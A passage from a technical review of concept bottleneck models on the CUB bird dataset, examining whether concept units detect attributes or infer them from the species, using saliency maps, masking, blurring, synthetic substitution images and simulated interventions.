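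*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses the AUC instead of accuracy, which is unsuitable for concepts that rarely occur because it rewards a model for favouring "absent". Among the models trained on instance-level labels, the one with 33-pixel patches has the lowest accuracy, about the same as always answering "absent". But it has the highest AUC, at 70%, compared with 67% for the CEM and 64% for the CBM, so it evidently learned something about the concepts that its accuracy does not reflect.

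An AUC of 70% still does not show that the model recognises attributes, because class lookup can also have an AUC well above 50%. If 80% of one species' photographs and 10% of another's are labelled "black wing", a model that recognises the two species can rank most of their photographs correctly without using the wings. Saralajew and colleagues do not report the AUC of perfect class lookup on the instance-level labels, which would be needed for comparison. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* recommends reporting how common each concept is and its recall (the share of its occurrences that a model finds). That would show whether the instance-level models simply predict fewer concepts.

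Even with these figures, it would be difficult to tell attribute detection from class lookup using ordinary photographs, because most birds in them look typical of their species. The difference is easier to measure by changing an attribute and leaving the rest of the bird unchanged, as Bader and colleagues tried to do with their synthetic images.

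## Testing trained models by hiding or replacing a body part

Researchers have hidden parts of birds in photographs to see whether concept scores fall, and have generated images of birds with an attribute that the species never has. These tests grew out of a simpler check that maps the pixels that contribute to a score without changing the photograph.

### Saliency maps

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, made saliency maps for CBMs trained on CUB's class-level labels. A saliency map gives each pixel a value for its influence on a score. The simplest of their three methods uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the photograph. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image, here random noise,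 to the photograph.

For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird. For "leg colour", none of the three methods highlighted the legs. The maps came from training photographs on which the models had predicted the concept correctly, so wrong predictions do not explain them. A jointly trained CBM and an independently trained one gave the same result. Under independent training the class error never reaches the concept units, so that error cannot be the cause.

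In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), Furby and colleagues also found that the highlighted areas generally did not match what a person would consider relevant. In one example, the models could predict "bill shorter than head" for a sparrow without needing its bill to be visible.

These maps give reason to suspect that a unit ignores the wing, but they don't prove it. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to pixels, which may differ from the effect of removing the wing. A map may also cover the whole bird because the method is imprecise, and Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. A few examples also don't show how common the problem is.

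Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, used the maps to measure how often concept scores came from the right part of the bird. They cropped the photographs to the bird, resized them and used Grad-CAM++, which works on the network's last feature map, to map where each concept score came from. They then drew a 90-by-90-pixel box around the map's peak and checked whether it contained CUB's keypoint for the right body part. They repeated this for every photograph with the concept and averaged the results over the concepts.

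For standard CBMs, the box contained the right part in 19% to 26% of cases with five convolutional networks, and in 12% to 14% with three vision transformers. If the images were 224 pixels square, the usual size for such networks, the box covered 16% of the image, so a box around a random point would have contained the right part up to 16% of the time. The convolutional networks did slightly better than that and the transformers slightly worse.

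Some of the failures may come from the maps. Grad-CAM++ assumes that each position in the last feature map describes the same position in the image, but Huang and colleagues point out that deep networks do not guarantee this. They therefore built a CBM with extra training penalties. Some keep the feature map aligned with the image. Another draws together the maps of concepts about the same part and pushes apart those of different parts. The average score rose from 19% to 59%, and species accuracy was at least as high as in the standard CBM.

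This model was trained on the same processed labels as the standard CBM, without part positions. Class-level labels therefore do not force concept units to use the wrong region of the image. Several rules fit these labels, and another training signal can favour a rule that uses the right part. But the penalties act directly on the maps used to compute the score, so the improvement still needs to be confirmed by a test that changes the image.

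### Hiding the part

In one example, Huang and colleagues removed the head from a photograph of a bird with a grey forehead, and a standard CBM's probability for "grey forehead" only fell from 86.4% to 82.7%. In a larger test, they blacked out the relevant part for ten groups of concepts, but compared only their own model with and without the extra penalties. Concept accuracy fell much more in the model with the penalties, which supports the claim that its units rely more on the right parts. They did not black out other parts for comparison, so some of the fall could come from the damage to the image.

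Raman and colleagues included that control. For each concept, they masked the relevant body part and, separately, parts that belong to other concepts, and measured the average absolute change in the concept's score. The mask was a black disc around the part's keypoint with a radius of 30% of the image width, but it left out any pixel closer to another part. Filling the mask with the average colour instead of black gave similar results. They ran the same test on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons:

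| Dataset | Model | Change when the relevant part or object is masked | Change when another is masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| COCO | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

A ProbCBM is related to the CEM and represents each concept by a probability distribution over vectors. A label-free CBM gets its concepts from a language model and an image-text model, without human concept labels.

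The changes on CUB are small partly because of the averaging. Only about a fifth of the class-level labels are "present", and masking the wing should not affect the score for a wing colour that the bird doesn't have. A perfect detector whose scores fell from 1 to 0 would therefore show an average change of only about 0.2. Its scores should not change at all when a different part is masked, but the CBM's changed almost as much as when the correct part was masked. Raman and colleagues report a difference of 4.7%, which matches their figures only if it is relative. In one of their examples, the prediction for tail colour stayed the same after they masked the tail, and they conclude that the model infers it from the body or head.

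On COCO, masking the right object changed the CBM's scores about 50% more than masking another object. COCO's concept labels vary from image to image, so this result is consistent with class-level labels being part of the problem. But it may also reflect that an object in a scene is easier to separate from its surroundings than a bird's throat is from its breast.

Failing this test doesn't prove class lookup either. Raman and colleagues' table also has results for their synthetic images with independent shapes. The CBM passed easily, with its scores changing by 0.500 when the right shape was masked and 0.052 when another was. The CEM's scores changed by 0.380 and 0.355. If these figures are right, a CEM can fail even when the rest of the image doesn't help it predict the concept. But according to the table's caption, the researchers did not run the masking test on the synthetic images, so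 the figures are in some doubt.

In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied label-free CBMs. They drew boxes around body parts in a sample of images, set the pixels inside to zero for each concept that GPT-4o judged to be present, and compared the concept's score before and after. According to Saralajew and colleagues, the scores kept 87% to 90% of their value.

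This percentage is hard to interpret because Jeon and colleagues applied the logistic function to the scores first. If a logit falls by half, from 1 to 0.5, the score falls from 0.73 to 0.62 and keeps 85% of its value. A score that keeps 87% could therefore reflect a considerable drop in the logit. The test also compares models with each other and has no control in which another region is deleted.

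Still, poor grounding must have causes besides majority voting. Majority voting cannot explain this result or Raman and colleagues' figures for the label-free CBM, because such models do not learn from CUB's attribute labels.

### Blurring with two controls

Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part for each concept that was present and measured how far the score fell. As controls, they blurred random regions and unrelated body parts. They tested a CEM and their model with 33-pixel patches, both trained on class-level labels. The figures for the controls below follow from the differences they report:

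| | 33-pixel patches | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in score, relevant part blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Fall in score, random region blurred | 0.082 | 0.017 |
| Fall in score, unrelated part blurred | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| Predicted class changes, relevant part blurred | 29.1% | 19.4% |

The columns are not directly comparable because the patch model's scores range from −1 to 1 and the CEM's from 0 to 1. The two models also differ in their networks, in how the photographs were cropped and in which concepts were tested.

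In the CEM's column, blurring the right part lowered the score by only 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part. If the scores start very close to 1, an absolute fall of 0.034 could still be substantial, but so could the nearly equal fall from blurring an unrelated part. For example, a fall from 0.999 to 0.965 reduces the logit from 6.9 to 3.3.

Yet blurring the relevant part changed the CEM's predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The species prediction depends on the concept vectors, which can change while the displayed scores stay almost the same. Saralajew and colleagues do not give the rate for blurring random or unrelated regions, so the 19.4% may be partly due to the general effect of blurring a bird photograph.

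The patch model responded strongly to blurring, but often when the wrong part was blurred. Blurring the head lowered its scores by 0.755 on average and changed the predicted species in 49.4% of cases. For other parts, the figures were 0.135 and 13.9%. This agrees with the earlier finding that the model often chose patches on the head for concepts about the rest of the body.

Hiding a part can't always show whether a model trained on class-level labels uses that part. These labels stay the same when the part is out of view, so a unit may learn to predict leg colour from the legs when they are visible and from the species when they aren't. Blurring the legs would leave this unit's score unchanged, as it would for a unit that never uses the legs. Telling the two units apart requires images in which the legs are the wrong colour for the species.

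### How the SUB images were made

Bader and colleagues created a dataset of such contradictions called SUB, short for "Substitutions on Caltech-UCSD Birds". Its 38,400 synthetic images show birds from 33 CUB species, each bird with one attribute replaced, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown. The species' other attributes are meant to stay the same.

FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. When Bader and colleagues prompted it for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, it drew an ordinary Blue Jay. They therefore generated two images at once from the same noise, one with that prompt and the other with a prompt for any bird with a yellow crown, which the model can draw easily.

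At each step the model predicts the noise to remove from the target image, $\epsilon^R$, and from the guide image, $\epsilon^G$. Bader and colleagues replaced the prediction for the target at each position $i$ with

$$\bar\epsilon^R_i = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}(\epsilon^R_i + \epsilon^G_i) & \text{if } |\epsilon^R_i - \epsilon^G_i| \text{ is among the smallest share } \eta \text{ of differences} \\ \epsilon^R_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

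and treated the guide in the same way. At the start $\eta$ is 1, so the two images develop identically. It then drops to 0, and each image follows its own prompt. By that time the target already has the rough layout of a bird with a yellow crown, and the rest of the process turns it into a Blue Jay. The researchers discard the guide.

Colours were the easiest attributes to replace. For shapes and patterns, the guide had to be a particular species, such as a Brown Thrasher for a spotted breast. For patterns, Bader and colleagues also kept the two images linked for longer during the process.

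They selected the species, attributes and images in several steps:

- They generated 20 ordinary images of each CUB species and kept the 33 species that a separate bird classifier recognised every time.
- They kept 45 attributes that InternVL-2.5-8B, a model that answers questions about images, could identify in CUB photographs with at least 90% accuracy. Combined with 33 species, this gave 1,485 pairings.
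- They generated 500 images per pairing, discarded those in which InternVL did not find the new attribute, and kept the 50 in which it was most confident. If fewer than 50 passed, they dropped the pairing, which left 831.
- Volunteers checked 40 images per attribute. Bader and colleagues removed attributes that the volunteers clearly confirmed in less than 90% of images, and pairings in which too much else had changed. This left 32 attributes and 768 pairings.

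In the separate test mentioned earlier, volunteers saw three images per pairing and chose from the options in the attribute's group. They picked the new attribute 94.0% of the time and chose something other than the original attribute 96.8% of the time. Only four people took part in the checks, but their answers suggest that the new attributes are easy to see.

The volunteers recognised the species less reliably. For six of the 33 species, they recognised the intended bird in no more than half of the images, and for only ten in more than 90%. Bader and colleagues consider this acceptable because the images are mainly meant to show attributes in new combinations. It matters more when testing whether a model has inferred the attribute from the species, since the model may identify the bird as a different species from the one intended.

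### What the models detected

Of the 32 new attributes, 17 are among the 112 concepts on which researchers usually train CBMs. Bader and colleagues measured how often each model detected the new attribute and how often it correctly rejected the one that had been replaced. Besides binary labels, they tried labels that reflect the annotators' confidence. The means and the first two baselines below follow from the definitions of the two measures:

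| Training labels | Model | New attribute detected | Removed attribute rejected | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level, binary | Independent CBM | 40.8% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| Class-level, binary | Joint CBM | 34.3% | 54.0% | 44.2% |
| Class-level, binary | CBM, concepts learned separately | 0.4% | 100.0% | 50.2% |
| Class-level, binary | CEM | 45.7% | 87.2% | 66.5% |
| Class-level, confidence | Independent CBM | 12.9% | 94.0% | 53.5% |
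| Class-level, confidence | Joint CBM | 5.8% | 94.0% | 49.9% |
| Instance-level, binary | Independent CBM | 32.8% | 73.6% | 53.2% |
| Instance-level, binary | Joint CBM | 27.1% | 67.1% | 47.1% |
| Instance-level, confidence | Independent CBM | 11.2% | 91.6% | 51.4% |
| Instance-level, confidence | Joint CBM | 6.1% | 92.4% | 49.2% |
| n/a | Always "absent" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| n/a | Perfect class lookup | 0% | 0% | 0% |
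| n/a | Volunteers | 94.0% | 96.8% | 95.4% |

Bader and colleagues emphasise that every model detected the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. A coin toss is too harsh a baseline, because these models learned from labels that are mostly "absent" and predict "absent" far more than half the time. The same tendency inflates their scores for rejecting the removed attribute, especially for the CBM that learns each concept separately.

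The mean of the two columns corrects for this. It is 50% for any model that reports the new attribute and the removed one equally often. A mean above 50% indicates that the model reports the new attribute more often than the removed one.

Of the two CBMs trained on binary class-level labels, the independent one reported the removed attribute in 48.4% of cases and its replacement in 40.8%. The joint one reported them in 46.0% and 34.3%. Both models therefore reported the species' usual attribute slightly more often than the one in the picture. On CUB's own test photographs, both had concept accuracies of about 97%.

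With instance-level labels, the independent CBM detected the new attribute less often (32.8% instead of 40.8%) but rejected the removed one much more often (73.6% instead of 51.6%). Most of this change is a shift towards predicting "absent". Averaged over the two attributes, the share of "present" predictions fell from about 45% to 30%. The mean of the detection and rejection rates rose by 7 points, enough that the model predicted the new attribute more often than the removed one. For the joint CBM, this mean rose by only 3 points and stayed below 50%.

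Instance-level labels no longer help when confidence labels are used. The mean was 2 points lower than with class-level labels for the independent CBM and 1 point lower for the joint CBM. All four models predicted "absent" in nearly every case, which left little room for a difference between them. This is probably because labels below 1 pull the scores down, so few reach the threshold for "present".

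Bader and colleagues give no margins of error for the models, and there are only 17 attributes, so gains of 3 and 7 points could depend on the training run or the choice of attributes. The comparison suggests at most a modest benefit from instance-level labels, and it doesn't show that changing the labels is enough to match people, who scored 95%.

The CEM has the highest mean by a wide margin, but its result is hard to trust. Its concept accuracy on CUB was only 81.3%, close to what a model would get by always answering "absent". The CEM that Saralajew and colleagues trained on class-level labels reached 95%, so Bader and colleagues may have trained or scored theirs differently. The mean of 66.5% also fits poorly with the blurring test, in which a CEM's scores hardly depended on the relevant part.

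### Do the models infer concepts from the class?

Bader and colleagues consider their results strong evidence that the models infer concepts from the predicted class. In their main example, the Blue Jay with the yellow crown, a CBM output exactly the concepts it had learned for the Blue Jay, including the blue crown.

The averages are less clear. A model that only looked up the class would score 0% in both columns, because it would never detect the new attribute and would always report the removed one. The CBMs trained on class-level labels are far from this, since they did not report the removed attribute in about half of the cases.

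A mean near 46% could come from at least two very different faults. The model could answer from the class in 54% of cases and read the picture correctly in the other 46%. Or the unfamiliar images could confuse it so much that its answers depended little on either the species or the crown.

The results on unedited synthetic images would help to separate these two explanations. Suppose a model predicted a blue crown in 48% of synthetic Blue Jays after the edit. If it had predicted one in 95% before the edit, the crown clearly affects its prediction. If it had predicted one in only 50%, the crown hardly matters and the model performs poorly on synthetic Blue Jays. Bader and colleagues tested a species classifier on unedited images but do not report the CBMs' concept predictions for those images.

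Bader and colleagues suggest that a CBM defaults to the concept list of the most similar species in its training data. It could still give some correct answers, because a jay with a yellow crown may resemble a species that has one. One could test this by checking whether all 112 predictions for a synthetic bird match the list of some species.

Saralajew and colleagues made this comparison with ordinary CUB photographs. A CEM's rounded concept scores differed from the closest species' list on an average of only 3.9 of the 112 concepts. For their patch model, the difference was 5.4 concepts. An annotator's labels differ from the list for the photographed species on about 20 concepts, although some of those differences are mistakes and another species' list may be closer. The models' predictions therefore seem much closer to a species' list than the annotators' labels are. The same calculation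 on SUB would show directly how often the CBMs output a species' complete list for a bird that no longer fits it.

### Correlated concepts as a rival explanation

A model could also get the crown wrong without recognising the species, because the edited Blue Jay still has a blue back and blue wings. If crown colour usually goes with the colour of these parts in the training data, a unit might predict "blue crown" from them. Heidemann and colleagues' finding that highly correlated concepts are harder to distinguish supports this explanation. Bader and colleagues report that their tests used synthetic birds built from separate attributes.

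Class lookup and correlation between concepts predict the same result for most SUB images, because the rest of the bird indicates both the species and its usual colours. Recolouring the back and wings but not the crown could distinguish the two. A unit that relies on neighbouring colours should then change its crown score, even if the head still identifies the bird as a Blue Jay.

The distinction matters when choosing labels, because black wings and black tails still occur together on real birds even when the labels are instance-level. If correlation is the larger problem, switching to instance-level labels should help only a little, as it does on SUB. But the gain would also be small if annotators' errors cancelled out much of the benefit, so this result doesn't establish that correlation is the larger problem.

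One proposed remedy is to train a separate network for each concept, so that the units share no features. In the table, this model predicted "absent" almost every time. This shows that the training failed on CUB, but it is little evidence about whether separate networks would reduce the effect of correlations if they learned to detect the attributes.

### Synthetic images and vision-language models

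The artificial look of SUB's images may explain some of the CBMs' errors, since the CBMs learned from photographs, but there is evidence that it doesn't explain all of them. The species classifier also learned from photographs, those in CUB, and it was right on every unedited image of the 33 species, so the generator's style did not prevent a good network from recognising the birds. The volunteers had little trouble with the attributes. InternVL identified the new attribute in every image that was kept, but only because Bader and colleagues had discarded the images in which it didn't.

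That selection should have made SUB easier, since it favoured the clearest examples. But a classifier that recognises whole birds may be less sensitive to an artificial texture than a unit trained to tell a striped breast from a spotted one. This problem affects the comparison between the two kinds of label less, because all the models were given the same synthetic images.

Bader and colleagues also tested six vision-language models, including versions of the widely used CLIP and SigLIP. These models learn to match images with text. Each model chose one option from the attribute's group, or "none". A model guessing at random would pick the new attribute 9.3% of the time and reject the original one 90.7% of the time.

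| Model | New attribute detected | Removed attribute rejected | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B32 | 39.2% | 73.1% | 56.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L14 | 45.5% | 73.2% | 59.4% |
| SigLIP B/16 | 45.2% | 77.5% | 61.4% |
| SigLIP 400m/16 | 45.7% | 81.7% | 63.7% |
| SigLIP2 B/16 | 40.0% | 76.6% | 58.3% |
| EVA-CLIP | 46.8% | 77.6% | 62.2% |
| Volunteers | 92.4% | 97.3% | 94.9% |

These models picked the new attribute four to five times as often as chance, so they do use the picture. But they also picked the original attribute two to three times as often as chance. Bader and colleagues call this a form of hallucination, because the model picks an attribute that is typical of the bird but isn't in the picture. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also treats concept hallucination as a known weakness of CLIP, along with its reliance on spurious features.

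These models were not trained on CUB's majority-voted labels, so those labels cannot have caused their errors. The captions they were trained on may have created a similar shortcut. People who post a picture of a Blue Jay are more likely to name the bird than to describe its crown, so a model that learns from such captions may associate the words "blue crown" with the whole bird.

The vision-language models nevertheless favoured the new attribute over the old one by roughly 1.5–2.5 to 1, while the CBMs trained on binary class-level labels favoured the old one. Some of this difference may arise because a vision-language model has to choose between yellow and blue, whereas a CBM scores each colour separately and can report both or neither. A fairer comparison would take the CBM's highest-scoring attribute in each group, which would also remove most of the effect of its tendency to predict "absent".

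## Correcting concepts by hand under majority-voted labels

Researchers usually test interventions on a concept bottleneck model with a program instead of a person. The program replaces the model's prediction for a concept with the "true" value, and the researchers record how far the class error falls. On CUB, the "true" value is usually the class-level label, so looking it up requires the species, which is what the model is supposed to predict.

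### How researchers simulate a correction

Koh and colleagues correct whole groups of concepts, in random order. A query about wing colour replaces the scores of all six wing colours at once, because a person who looks at a wing can name its colour. In the independently trained model, the class predictor $f$ receives the corrected label itself, 0 or 1. The sequential and joint models use logits, so a correction sets the logit to the 95th percentile of its training values if the label is 1, and to the 5th percentile if it is 0.

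The paper gives two rules for correcting concepts when parts are hidden, and the rules have very different effects. According to the main text, a correction replaces a concept only if the photograph shows it. According to the appendix, correcting a group of concepts sets any hidden concept in it to 0, whatever the class-level label.

Koh and colleagues call their CUB results "still optimistic", because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and all birds of a species share the same concept values. Their knee X-ray experiment doesn't rely on shared values, since each correction inserts what a radiologist recorded for that particular knee. Two corrections reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. Corrections can therefore help with instance-level labels, at least when specialists provide the labels.

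### Why correcting every concept gives 0% error

In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Shin, Jo and colleagues report that correcting all the concepts reduces the species error on CUB to 0%. The class-level labels explain this. Once the program has replaced all 112 scores, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = f\big(t_1(Y), \dots, t_{112}(Y)\big)$$

where $Y$ is the true species and $t_j(Y)$ its stored label for concept $j$. The photograph no longer has any influence. Each species has its own list of labels, so $f$ receives a code for the right answer.

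A linear layer is enough to read this code. Let $c_s$ be the list for species $s$, and give that species the score

$$(2c_s - 1)\cdot c - \sum_j c_{sj}$$

For any binary input $c$, this equals minus the number of concepts on which $c$ differs from $c_s$. The true species scores 0 and every other species scores below 0. Under independent training, $f$ is also trained on exactly these 200 lists, so the fully corrected test only repeats its training inputs.

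The error would be 0% even if the concept units produced random numbers. The result confirms that the lists are distinct and that $f$ has learned them, but it isn't evidence that the units detect attributes.

Partial corrections are more informative, because $f$ still uses the model's other scores. Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 concepts to halve the error when they chose them at random, but only 12 when they started with those the model was least certain about. But each corrected value also helps rule out species with a different label, so part of the gain comes from species information that the photograph may not show.

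An expert would mostly enter the same values as the program for a typical bird in full view. The simulation is less realistic for atypical birds and hidden parts, where an expert would often enter different values.

### The comparison with SkinCon

On SkinCon, whose labels dermatologists assigned image by image, the error was still about 29% after Shin and colleagues had corrected every concept. It is tempting to attribute the whole difference from CUB to the kind of label, but the two tests differ in several other ways:

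| | CUB | SkinCon |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 11,788 | 3,230 |
| Concepts | 112 | 22 |
| Classes | 200 species | Benign or malignant |
| Error measure | Share of images misclassified | Average of the error rates for the two classes |
| Error from always giving the same answer | About 99.5% | 50% |
| Error with every concept corrected | 0% | About 29% |

The 22 skin concepts may not contain enough information to tell whether a lesion is malignant. Shin and colleagues found a similar effect in artificial data. When they hid half of the concepts from the model and corrected all the others, the error was still about 13%, compared with zero when they hid none.

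Majority voting on SkinCon would give all malignant lesions one list of 22 signs and all benign lesions another, so the labels would no longer describe individual patients. If the two lists differed on even one sign, correcting every concept would still bring the error to 0%.

### The practical case for majority voting

Shin and colleagues also ran the CUB test with the annotators' original labels instead of majority-voted ones. Corrections then made the species predictions worse. The error never fell when they chose concepts at random or by the model's uncertainty. It fell initially when they corrected the model's largest mistakes first, which requires knowing the labels in advance, but it fell less than with majority voting and began to rise again after about ten corrections. They had added a layer to the class predictor $f$ for this test so that it could learn more complex relationships,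 which makes it unlikely that the predictions got worse because $f$ was too simple.

The results of Saralajew and colleagues suggest a better explanation. Their CBM trained on instance-level labels identified 58% of the birds, compared with 37.5% for a classifier given only one annotator's answers. Correcting every concept leaves $f$ with only those answers. The model's own scores, learned from many annotators, are evidently more informative about the species than one annotator's answers. The two studies used different networks, so the figures are only a rough guide to what happened in Shin and colleagues' test.

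Real variation, like noise, makes corrections less useful. Shin and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which they controlled the variation. They created 100 classes with 100 examples each and gave each class a list of 100 binary concepts. The classes came in pairs whose lists differed on only two concepts. For each example, they then reversed each concept value with probability $d$ and generated the input from the resulting values. As $d$ increased, the error rose both before and after the corrections.

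It is possible to calculate how much error must remain. Suppose a classifier knows an example's concept values exactly and only has to choose between the two classes in a pair. It is misled if both distinguishing concepts are reversed, which has probability $d^2$. If only one is reversed, which has probability $2d(1-d)$, it has to guess. Its error is therefore

$$d^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2d(1-d) = d$$

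When 10% of the values are reversed, at least 10% of the predictions are wrong even after every concept is corrected perfectly. Majority voting would restore the original lists and remove this error.

These results strongly support using class-level labels in the CUB benchmark, because the models identify more species and corrections improve their predictions. Class-level labels may also approximate an expert's labels better than the original annotations do, because voting removes most of the crowd workers' random mistakes. Without voting, the test would partly measure the harm from those mistakes.

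### When the helpful correction contradicts the photograph

Majority voting can mislabel birds that look different from most of their species. Shin and colleagues give the example of the Black Tern. Most of its photographs in CUB show black underparts, but some show white ones. Majority voting gives every Black Tern the label "black underparts".

Suppose a model is given a photograph of a white-bellied Black Tern and predicts "black underparts". The concept is wrong for this bird, but it leads $f$ to the right species. A user who changes black to white to match the photograph can make the species prediction wrong. If the model had predicted white and misidentified the bird, changing white to black would help, even though it contradicts the photograph.

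This pattern appeared in the model's predictions. The model tended to predict black underparts for the minority birds, and corrections reduced the species error only when they changed the value to the majority one. Shin and colleagues show this for one species and do not estimate how many CUB photographs are affected. A careful user might do even more damage by also correcting belly and breast colour, which are separate groups in CUB, because each accurate answer would move the concept list further from the Black Tern's.

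Shin and colleagues worry more about datasets that describe people. Suppose a model predicts occupations from photographs, race is one of its concepts, and most physicians in the data are white. Majority voting would label all physicians as white, and the model might then recognise an Asian physician as a physician only if it also predicted that he was white. They concede that this thought experiment may be exaggerated, but the mechanism is the same as for the Black Tern.

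### When a part is hidden

Setting hidden concepts to 0, as in Koh and colleagues' appendix, can cause new errors. Shin and colleagues tested this rule on photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. But the species error kept rising as they corrected more concepts, to more than seven times its starting value. This did not happen when they made corrections without setting hidden concepts to 0.

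The error increases because $f$ was trained with 0 meaning "absent", while the rule uses 0 for "not visible". If a Black Tern's wings are hidden, the rule sets "black wing" to 0, but every Black Tern has a 1 for that concept in the training labels. The starting error was probably small because the concept predictions for these photographs were perfect, so a sevenfold increase may still affect fairly few birds.

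A real user could easily make the same mistake by switching "black wing" off when the wing is out of view. Shin and colleagues recommend not setting hidden concepts to 0. Keeping the model's prediction is safer for identifying the species, but if the model was trained on class-level labels, that prediction may be a guess based on the rest of the bird.

Another option is to give "unknown" its own value. In their test of annotators' labels, Saralajew and colleagues coded "present" as 1, "absent" as −1 and hidden labels as 0. In a linear classifier, a concept with the value 0 adds nothing to any species' score. This keeps $f$ from treating "unknown" as "absent", but it cannot replace the missing information, and accuracy fell when they hid all the uncertain labels. A CBM could do better, because it can keep its own predictions for the concepts that a user skips.

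### Recent tests with other kinds of correction

Corrections based on the true class are still common. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) tests interventions on CUB with Koh and colleagues' 112 labels. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) captions images and classifies them from the captions. Its test of "human intervention" adds the top-ranked concept of the true class to each caption. This raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes the model most often got wrong. Nobody checked whether the added concept was visible in the image, so the gain shows that the classifier responds to a hint about the class.

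*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead uses a separate list of positive concepts for each image. On CUB, strengthening the scores of these concepts raised species accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2%. Across the 5,794 test photographs, it corrected 61% of the errors (about 830) but made 9.9% of the correct predictions wrong (about 440). In a control test, the researchers reassigned the concepts at random while keeping the number per image the same, and they conclude that the benefit depends on choosing the right concepts. The test still used stored labels, so it does not show which concepts a person would change.

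### What people do when they can correct a model

The best evidence about people on CUB comes from *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, by Bogani, Debole and colleagues. They asked 342 people to tell Le Conte's Sparrows from Savannah Sparrows and randomly assigned them to four kinds of support:

| Support | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Model's species prediction | 79% |
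| Prediction and six concepts | 82% |
| Prediction and six concepts that participants could change | 83% |

Letting participants change the concepts, rather than only see them, added just one percentage point to their accuracy, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants were right in 88% of the trials in which they changed a concept and in 79% of the others, but they chose when to intervene, so this gap may partly reflect their motivation or which birds they found easy.

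The participants also behaved very differently from the simulated expert. They changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and 5% of the concepts it got right, and 35% of participants never changed any. A simulation that corrects every mistake therefore shows how much a model could gain from an ideal user, which may be far more than it gains from an ordinary one.

Bogani and colleagues left out photographs with hidden parts and checked the concept labels of the remaining 20 photographs by hand, so the study cannot show what happens with atypical birds or hidden parts. They also chose six concepts on which the class-level labels of the two species differ, so a full set of correct answers always identified the bird's species.

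Their model is also a useful test of class-level training because they trained its concept detectors on the other 198 species, so the detectors could not have learned the lists for these two sparrows. The reported precision and recall imply that the detectors were right on about 61% of the concept labels, compared with 50% for always answering "absent" and about 95% for CBMs tested on familiar species. Some of the gap from 95% may be due to the concepts, which included subtle differences between similar sparrows, and to the simpler model, which was built on a frozen image network.

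People may also change concepts for reasons other than correcting mistakes. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), Furby and colleagues studied experts and lay people. About half of the experts' interventions corrected errors, and the rest adjusted concepts to see how the model would respond. Among lay people using accurate models, nearly 75% of interventions were such adjustments. With class-level training, this kind of experiment can easily produce a list of concepts that matches no species in the training data, so $f$ has never learned what to predict for it.

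Saralajew and colleagues raise a further concern about sequential and joint training, in which $f$ learns from the model's own scores. If the "black wing" score reflects the shape of the head, $f$ learns to use it as evidence about the head. When a user looks at the wing and changes the score, $f$ will still use the new score as evidence about the head. The localisation and blurring tests by Saralajew and colleagues make this plausible, but they did not test interventions. Nobody in these studies measured how often a truthful correction by a real user makes the species prediction worse.

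## The noise in instance-level labels and attempts to repair it

Instance-level labels encourage a model to use the part of the image that shows the wing, but on CUB each label records the judgement of a single non-expert. CBMs and CEMs trained on these labels identified fewer birds correctly, and correcting a model with them made its species predictions worse. Researchers have tried to repair the labels or make training less sensitive to their errors. Whether a repair can work depends on the kind of error, because a model can average out random errors across photographs but not errors shared by all photographs of a species.

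### Random errors and errors shared by a class

Suppose annotators mislabel whether a bird has black wings at a rate $e$, whatever the photograph shows. They then mark "black wing" on a fraction $1-e$ of the black-winged birds and a fraction $e$ of the others. Given enough photographs, a wing detector trained with the usual cross-entropy loss learns to output these two fractions as its scores, which differ by $1-2e$. At an error rate of 20%, it gives black-winged birds a score of 0.8 and other birds 0.2, instead of 1 and 0. Rounding these scores still gives the right answer for every bird.

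Suppose every photograph of one black-winged species is labelled "not black". A unit that detects wing colour will disagree with all of these labels, and adding more such photographs does not help. A unit that recognises the species can make an exception for it and fit the labels perfectly. Training on errors shared by a whole class therefore favours units that identify the class over units that detect the concept. These errors also go unnoticed if the test labels contain them.

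Real annotators make errors of both kinds, so instance-level labels are not free of class-wide errors. If 30% of workers call a rufous belly red, a model can still learn the right colour for that species, but if 70% do, the model learns "red", and majority voting extends the error to every label for the species.

Training can also add label errors. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* points out that researchers routinely crop training images at random. A crop may cut off the tail but leave the tail labels unchanged, so even perfect instance-level labels would contain some errors during training.

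### How random errors affect a CBM

In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) measured how noise in concept labels harms CBMs. They flipped each binary label independently with a fixed probability between 10% and 40%, then trained CBMs on the noisy labels. They used CUB and Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a collection of mammal photographs with one attribute list per class.

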